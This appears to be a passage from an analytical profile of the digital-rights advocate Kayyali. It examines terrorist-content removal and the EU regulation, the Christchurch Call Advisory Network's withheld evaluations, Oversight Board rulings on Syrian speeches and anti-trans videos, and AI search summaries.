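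### The case for speed, and the EU regulation

Platforms have good reasons to remove terrorist content quickly and automatically. YouTube took down 33 million videos of all kinds in 2018, roughly 90,000 a day, far more than people could find by watching every upload. Propaganda also influences viewers early, before a reviewer sees it. *Regulating terrorist content on social media* cites YouTube figures showing that the company removed over 150,000 videos for violent extremism from June to December 2017. Software flagged 98% of them, and YouTube removed nearly half within two hours of upload.

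Kayyali accepts the aim but argued, in EFF's announcement of *Caught in the Net*, that "just taking it down" also damages real efforts to fight extremism, because some of the people who lose their channels are gathering evidence against extremists. This is persuasive, but it doesn't show that slower removal would do less harm overall. Nobody has the numbers for that comparison. When Kayyali and their co-authors wrote in 2019, no major platform published its error rate, and the archives cannot measure how much recruitment fast removal prevents. Removing videos quickly and preserving evidence conflict less than either side tends to suggest, because a platform could hide a video within minutes and keep a copy for investigators. That would save the evidence, though the privacy problem Kayyali describes would remain.

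In September 2018, the European Commission proposed a regulation on terrorist content that would require platforms to remove a post within an hour of an order from a national authority. Platforms would also have to take "proactive measures", including automated ones, to find such content and stop it reappearing. Systematic failure to comply could bring fines of up to 4% of global turnover. In a post for WITNESS (2018), Kayyali objected that the regulation would "open the floodgates" to automated moderation by systems that no outsider had audited, and that repressive governments would copy it. They noted that Germany's law on rapid removal had already served as a model for Russia's.

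The second part of the proposal, proactive measures, was the greater danger to archives because it meant searching everything. A removal order identifies a particular post, which a person can remove within the hour without a classifier.

The January 2019 letter from WITNESS and 25 other signatories asked Parliament to reject the whole regulation (WITNESS, 2019). In April, Parliament kept it but excluded automatic filters, according to Greens/EFA's *Parliament improves the text to protect our freedoms* (2019). Many groups had lobbied for changes, so WITNESS deserves only part of the credit. Mnemonic later joined 61 organisations in urging members to reject the final text, but it passed in April 2021 without a final vote, which EDRi criticised in *European Parliament confirms new online censorship powers*. Southey (2021), in *Statement on the passing of the EU regulation*, confirms that the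 regulation kept the one-hour deadline.

### When the software is right about the rule

Better classifiers would not have stopped Meta from removing posts by two Facebook users in Syria. On 28 November 2024, one of them, a self-described journalist, posted a speech by a commander of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the rebel group then advancing on the Assad government. Another user reported the post, and Meta removed it within 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views. On 7 December, the second user posted a picture of the HTS leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, with a passage from his speech that day. Meta's systems detected and removed it automatically within minutes. HTS took Damascus the next day, and al-Sharaa later became interim president.

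The Oversight Board's October 2025 decision, *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict*, overturned Meta's removal of two posts. Kayyali had left the Board by January 2025, before it announced the cases that May. The Board agreed with Meta that the posts broke its rules. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham was on Meta's list of dangerous organisations, the posts shared the group's official messages without comment, and both contained calls to kill. Meta removes such posts if the user's intent is unclear. A majority nevertheless held that Meta should have left them up as newsworthy, because Syrians under a censoring government needed to know where the fighting was and reposting the speeches was unlikely to cause more fighting. A minority thought the posts relayed orders to kill and offered little that would keep civilians safe.

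Kayyali usually argues about false positives, but these were not false positives under Meta's policy. Neither were some of the most valuable pieces of evidence, such as the videos on al-Werfalli's own profiles. A perfect classifier would remove such material even faster, so to preserve it, the platform has to change the rule or keep a copy.

Meta restored the posts. The Board also wanted Meta to study how its ban on relaying such groups' messages affects civilians in wartime. In *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), Meta promised consultations but did not commit to formal research. Meta said it would assess whether it could relax the ban during a crisis.

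Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may reduce the other kind of error. Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun using them as a second check on some posts before acting on them. Kayyali reports that some researchers think such models could apply many policies at once more accurately, but expects them to reproduce the biases of earlier systems. The models might well be better at recognising a caption that condemns an attack. The picture of al-Sharaa had no caption, though, and the Board pointed out that people who fear surveillance have good reason not to write one.

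### Search engines and AI summaries

Footage that stays online is of little use if nobody can find it. In *In an Age of Information Gatekeeping, Don't Just Google It*, Kayyali (2025) argues that personalised results, paid placement and pages tuned to rank highly already narrowed what people saw in search engines, and that AI-written summaries narrow it further because users can skip the original source. The summaries can also be wrong, and Kayyali cites University of Washington research in which an AI search engine invented information, for example by merging quotations from two sources. They also cite a study suggesting that a top-ranked site could lose about 79% of its traffic from a query when a summary appears above it.

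Kayyali advises checking citations, going directly to trusted sources, reading books and asking people. The traffic figures are better evidence of harm to publishers than of harm to readers, and Kayyali offers no evidence that acquaintances are more reliable than a search engine. Kayyali's stronger argument is that a summary makes people less likely to look at the source and notice a mistake.

In both of these 2025 articles, Kayyali raises concerns about AI that companies already use and does not discuss risks from more advanced systems. The closest reference is a link in the guide's reading list to an explainer on how generative AI differs from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

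## Advising and criticising those who set the rules: the Christchurch Call and the Oversight Board

Kayyali has mostly argued with governments and platforms from outside, but has also worked in two bodies that advise or correct them. The Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN) can only give advice, whereas the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta.

### The Call and its advisers

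On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Other users copied the video and spread it widely. Two months later, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies pledge to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. New Zealand's foreign ministry says the commitments are voluntary and that supporters must respect human rights, including freedom of expression, when carrying them out. It counted more than 50 countries and international organisations and ten technology companies among the early supporters. The United States joined in 2021, under President Biden.

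According to the Internet Governance Project (2023), a group of researchers at Georgia Tech, New Zealand and France drafted the commitments in consultation with the big American platforms, and many civil society groups felt excluded. The Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN) gave such groups a formal role from September 2019. The Centre for Internet and Society's *CIS joins the Christchurch Call Advisory Network* lists EFF, the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Council on American-Islamic Relations among the members. Some members worked on free expression and others on counter-radicalisation or support for victims, so they did not necessarily want the same things from a platform.

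Kayyali, then at WITNESS, was a founding co-chair of the network. WITNESS had commented on the Call before its launch and joined the network so that the people most affected by extremist content, and by its removal, would have a voice.

### The 2019 speech

On 23 September 2019, Kayyali spoke for the network at a meeting on the Call during the UN General Assembly, before more than a dozen heads of state and the leaders of technology companies. In the speech, which WITNESS (2019) published, they asked who was deciding what counted as extremist. Kayyali said that platforms had concentrated for years on material from the Arab and Muslim world and had removed notorious white supremacists only in the previous year, and that the platforms' software had meanwhile deleted large amounts of human rights footage. As an example of how such footage can be used, Kayyali cited YouTube videos of a 2014 barrel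 bombing in Syria that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later used as evidence.

Kayyali asked the Call's supporters to balance rights such as life, safety and free expression rather than sacrifice one for another. They also wanted platforms to work with human rights defenders to preserve footage, and affected communities and technical experts to have a say. Kayyali said the pace of the work favoured professional organisations from Europe and the English-speaking world, which had the money and time to keep up. Kayyali thought any technical solution would be "a bandaid on a broken arm" if nobody dealt with the injustice that feeds extremism.

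WITNESS warned about governments more bluntly in its introduction to the speech. It wrote that some of the Call's signatories had called political opponents or human rights defenders terrorists, and that this was "incredibly dangerous". A government that can decide who is a terrorist can target its critics under a promise to remove terrorist content. Kayyali's question about who decides raises the same worry, but the examples in the speech were all about platforms.

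Deborah Brown spoke at the same meeting for the Association for Progressive Communications, a digital rights group and fellow CCAN member. She wanted companies to open their databases of affected content to independent audit and to give users in every country and language a way to seek redress. She also called for judicial oversight. Her requests were easier to check than Kayyali's hope that the Call would become more "holistic and thoughtful", since an outsider could establish in a year or two whether, for example, a company had opened its database.

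### Ten supporters under evaluation

The Call quickly led supporters to set up procedures for alerting each other when footage of an attack spreads. It also led GIFCT, the industry forum behind the shared hash database, to agree to become an independent organisation. But the governments announced a new crisis procedure and GIFCT's reform at the same meeting where they announced CCAN's creation, so the network's advice cannot have caused either change, although some future members had commented earlier.

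Kayyali was still co-chair in 2021 and had moved to Mnemonic. That year Douek and Jurecic interviewed them for the Lawfare Podcast about two years of speaking for civil society, the United States' decision to join the Call, and the risks of overaggressive moderation. At the Call's summit that May, InternetNZ, a member of the network, said participants had agreed on the principles of working together and now had to put them "more fully into practice" (Scoop, *Christchurch Call Summit Charts Next Steps*).

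CCAN tried to find out whether they had. In May 2022 it began a pilot evaluation of ten supporters: Australia, Canada, France, India, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Google (with YouTube), Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. It surveyed them, did its own desk research and wrote a report on each. Crump (2024), in *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports*, reproduces the Internet Governance Project's account of what happened next. Senior officials and company staff who had not taken part in the evaluation objected to the drafts. CCAN heard that if it published the reports, some countries would stop dealing with it and relations with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". Most members voted against publishing the full reports, and the Internet Governance Project resigned in protest.

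New Zealand's government confirmed much of this. It acknowledged that supporters had objected and that the Call's secretariat had warned that publication could undermine trust, but it refused to release the objections because doing so could damage the country's international relations. It said the drafts were shared in November 2023, but they probably went out earlier, since the project left on 9 November and that would allow nine days at most for the objections, the consultation and the vote.

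In the summary it did publish, CCAN said it had found it "much harder" to obtain evidence that supporters had acted on their commitments than evidence that they intended to. Supporters rarely labelled work as a response to the Call, so CCAN could not easily measure the Call's effect. This is a serious criticism, but without the individual reports a reader cannot tell which governments and companies it applies to. But Milton Mueller, who founded the Internet Governance Project and worked on the evaluation, said in Newstalk ZB's *'We weren't encouraged to criticise'* (2024) that India did not seem to have much of an official commitment to the Call.

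Mueller's group concluded that CCAN had lost its independence and that too many members withheld criticism to keep their access to officials. But the members who voted with the majority faced a real dilemma, because an adviser with no formal powers depends on governments being willing to talk to it. Mueller's group itself credited France and New Zealand with seeking advice in good faith. The accounts of the vote do not mention Kayyali, so Kayyali's position on it is unknown.

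The evaluation had one traceable effect, on the Call's procedures. After their November 2023 summit, the Call's leaders endorsed a process for evaluating how supporters meet their commitments, and a spokesperson told Newstalk ZB that the process would draw on CCAN's pilot. It is harder to find a government or company that changed how it treats content because of CCAN's advice.

New Zealand and France then took a step towards making the Call non-governmental by announcing the Christchurch Call Foundation in May 2024. Ardern was named as its patron, and its work was to include new problems such as AI-generated content. Philanthropic donors and members of the Call's community had already made pledges to it, according to Scoop's *NZ/France PMs Announce Launch Of Christchurch Call Foundation*.

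### Two statements on Gaza

In October 2024, a year after the dispute over the reports, CCAN did criticise signatories in public. It issued a statement on the war in Gaza, which had begun after Hamas's attack on Israel a year earlier and was spreading to Lebanon. CPN-PREV, a Canadian member of the network, works on preventing violent extremism. Its *Christchurch Call Advisory Network's Public Statement Marking One Year of War* (2024) quotes the statement's opening. The network drew attention, "again", to actions by the warring parties, governments, technology companies and others that were inconsistent with the Call. It acknowledged that not all the parties had signed, but wanted signatories to oppose such actions and keep their own commitments.

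Kayyali, by then a member of the network's core committee, published a personal statement that went further. They wrote that companies which had signed the Call "have helped automate the silencing and mass killing of Palestinians", and now of Lebanese people. They pointed out that the United States, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were parties to the Call, while Israel, Hamas, Hezbollah and Lebanon were not. In Kayyali's view, these signatories had acted against the Call's "underlying commitment to human rights".

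The wording matters because the Call is about online content. Wrongly deleting Palestinians' posts would clearly fall within its scope. Helping an army to kill people would be far worse, but it would breach the Call only if the Call's general language on human rights covers everything a signatory does. Kayyali reads it that broadly. A company could reply that it had promised only to deal with terrorist content lawfully, and because the Call is voluntary, no court can settle the question.

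Kayyali stayed on the core committee after making these accusations. Their Tech Policy Press biography from January 2025 still lists the seat.

### How the Oversight Board decides

The Oversight Board has the kind of power that CCAN lacks, but only over Meta and only one case at a time. A user who disagrees with Meta's decision on a post can appeal to the Board, which chooses which cases to hear. It invites comments from the public and statements from the users involved, and asks Meta questions. Its members (21 in April 2025) then judge the decision against Meta's own rules and international human rights standards. When they disagree, as they often do, the majority prevails and the published decision also explains the minority's view.

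The Board bases the human rights part of its analysis on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds states. It applies Article 19 to Meta because the company has committed itself to UN principles on business and human rights. A restriction on speech must pass three tests: the rule must be clear enough for users to follow, it must serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and removal must be necessary and proportionate, meaning the least intrusive measure that would work. When a post may amount to incitement, the Board also considers the political context, the speaker's status and intent, the content and form of the post, how far it spread, and how likely and imminent any harm is.

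*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, objects that the Board's rulings are binding only as long as Meta agrees to be bound by them. The Board says that even its policy recommendations, which Meta can decline, have led Meta to use warning screens and labels for AI-generated content as alternatives to removal. A warning screen is a useful compromise for the graphic war footage that Kayyali wanted to keep online.

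### The two videos

In *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, published on 23 April 2025, a majority of the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that two posts should stay up. In one, a woman filmed herself confronting a transgender woman in a women's bathroom at an American university, and the caption called the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The other showed a transgender girl winning a state-level race, named her although she was a minor, and called her a boy. The posts drew about 43,000 and 140,000 views respectively.

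Meta loosened its hateful conduct rules on 7 January 2025, after users had posted the videos. All the members agreed that neither post broke the new rules. They disagreed about the old ones, which had banned statements denying that a protected group exists. The majority thought that calling one person a boy who thinks he is a girl did not amount to saying that transgender people do not exist. The minority answered that the captions treated all transgender identity as a delusion. It also saw both posts as calls to exclude transgender women and girls, whereas the majority pointed out that neither post called for anyone to leave or be disqualified.

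Under Meta's separate rules on bullying, the runner's case depended on whether she was a "voluntary public figure". If she was not, the post broke the ban on misgendering a minor. Meta classed her as one partly because she had spoken to a school newspaper the year before. The Board found that interview insufficient, but the majority reached the same result because she had chosen to compete in a high-profile championship after earlier media attention. The minority replied that she had chosen to run a race, and that the press was interested in her gender identity, which she could not control. The minority's argument is stronger, because the majority's reasoning would require a transgender girl who is good at her sport to give up either the competition or some of her protection from abuse.

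On human rights law, the majority held that access to bathrooms and sport is a matter of public debate and that neither post was likely to incite imminent violence. It added that removing prejudiced speech tends to drive people to other platforms, where they mix with people who share their views and may become more intolerant. The minority held that Meta was obliged to remove the posts because growing violence against LGBTQIA+ people and the targeting of identifiable individuals, one of them a child, created an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence.

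### Too lenient or too strict

Kayyali criticised the Board in *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* (2025). Tech Policy Press lists the article between Kayyali's pieces of 22 April and June, so it most likely responds to the Board's decisions of 23 April. Its most likely subject is the ruling on the videos. Platformer's article on that ruling has a similar title, *The Oversight Board gives Meta a pass on anti-trans posts*. In *Meta Oversight Board Allows Anti-Trans Hate From Others* (2025), the LGBTQ media advocacy group GLAAD accused the Board of allowing users' hate while telling Meta to remove its own, a reference to the Board's recommendation that Meta delete the word "transgenderism" from its rules.

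Kayyali had left the Board by the time it ruled. The Board announced the cases on 29 August 2024, according to Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), but it is unclear whether Kayyali still worked there then. Nothing on the public record connects Kayyali with these cases or any other.

The Board was not lenient across the board that day. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (2025) summarises all eleven cases:

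| Posts | Meta's original decision | The Board's view |
|---|---|---|
| Two videos about transgender people | Left up | Leave up (majority) |
| Two posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag | Left up | Leave up (majority) |
| Two posts about migrants, from Poland and Germany | Left up | Remove (majority) |
| Three posts supporting the 2024 UK riots | Left up | Remove (unanimous) |
| A drag artist's video using a reclaimed slur | Removed | Meta was wrong to remove it |
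| A comment about people with Down syndrome | Meta's systems missed it | Blatantly dehumanising |

The phrase "gives hate a pass" also fits the flag ruling, because the Board found that those posts broke Meta's rule on hateful ideologies and still wanted them left up. But the Board also ordered Meta to take down five posts that the company had chosen to keep.

Those five are relevant to doubts about the Board's independence. The Washington Post's *Anti-trans posts pass muster under Meta’s new hate-speech rules* (2025) reported that Meta's top policy officials had warned the Board in 2024 to treat the two video cases with extreme sensitivity, although executives rarely discuss particular cases with it. The warning looked improper at best, but it does not show that Meta got the result it wanted by asking. On the day it ruled on the cases, the Board also criticised Meta for announcing its January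 changes hastily and without publishing any human rights assessment of them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected from the other direction, complaining that a series of the Board's decisions, mostly on hate speech, showed a "limited and inconsistent view of free expression", even though the Board's charter makes protecting expression its purpose. The migrant ruling probably supports that complaint best, because one of the two posts came from a Polish political party before the 2024 European Parliament elections. The majority found that the party's post used a racist slur and that both posts raised the risk of violence in an already tense campaign. A critic on Kayyali's side could agree that the Board was inconsistent but draw the opposite conclusion, because the minority had described a similarly tense atmosphere around transgender people in the United States.

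A high threshold for removal also protects speech that Kayyali has reason to defend. In September 2024 a majority of the Board held that "From the river to the sea", a slogan common at protests in support of Palestinians, does not by itself break Meta's rules. A minority wanted to ban it by default. Human Rights Watch (2024), which had argued for the majority's position, welcomed the result. The minority in the video cases offered a good reason for supporting this ruling while opposing the one on the videos, which is that a slogan does not single out a named child.

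The bathroom video also exposed a separate problem with who must report abuse. Nine users reported the video, but Meta's bullying rules protect a private adult from misgendering only if that person makes the report. Meta told the Board that it would have found a violation if the woman in the video had reported it herself. Even then, Meta might have missed her report, because its systems combine multiple reports about the same post and may discard the target's. Meta's retreat from automated detection in January 2025 should spare some of the war footage Kayyali wants to protect, but it could leave people like the woman in the video with more abuse to find and report. The Board recommended that Meta let users name a trusted account to report on their behalf, and that, when there are multiple reports, Meta choose the one most likely to come from the target.
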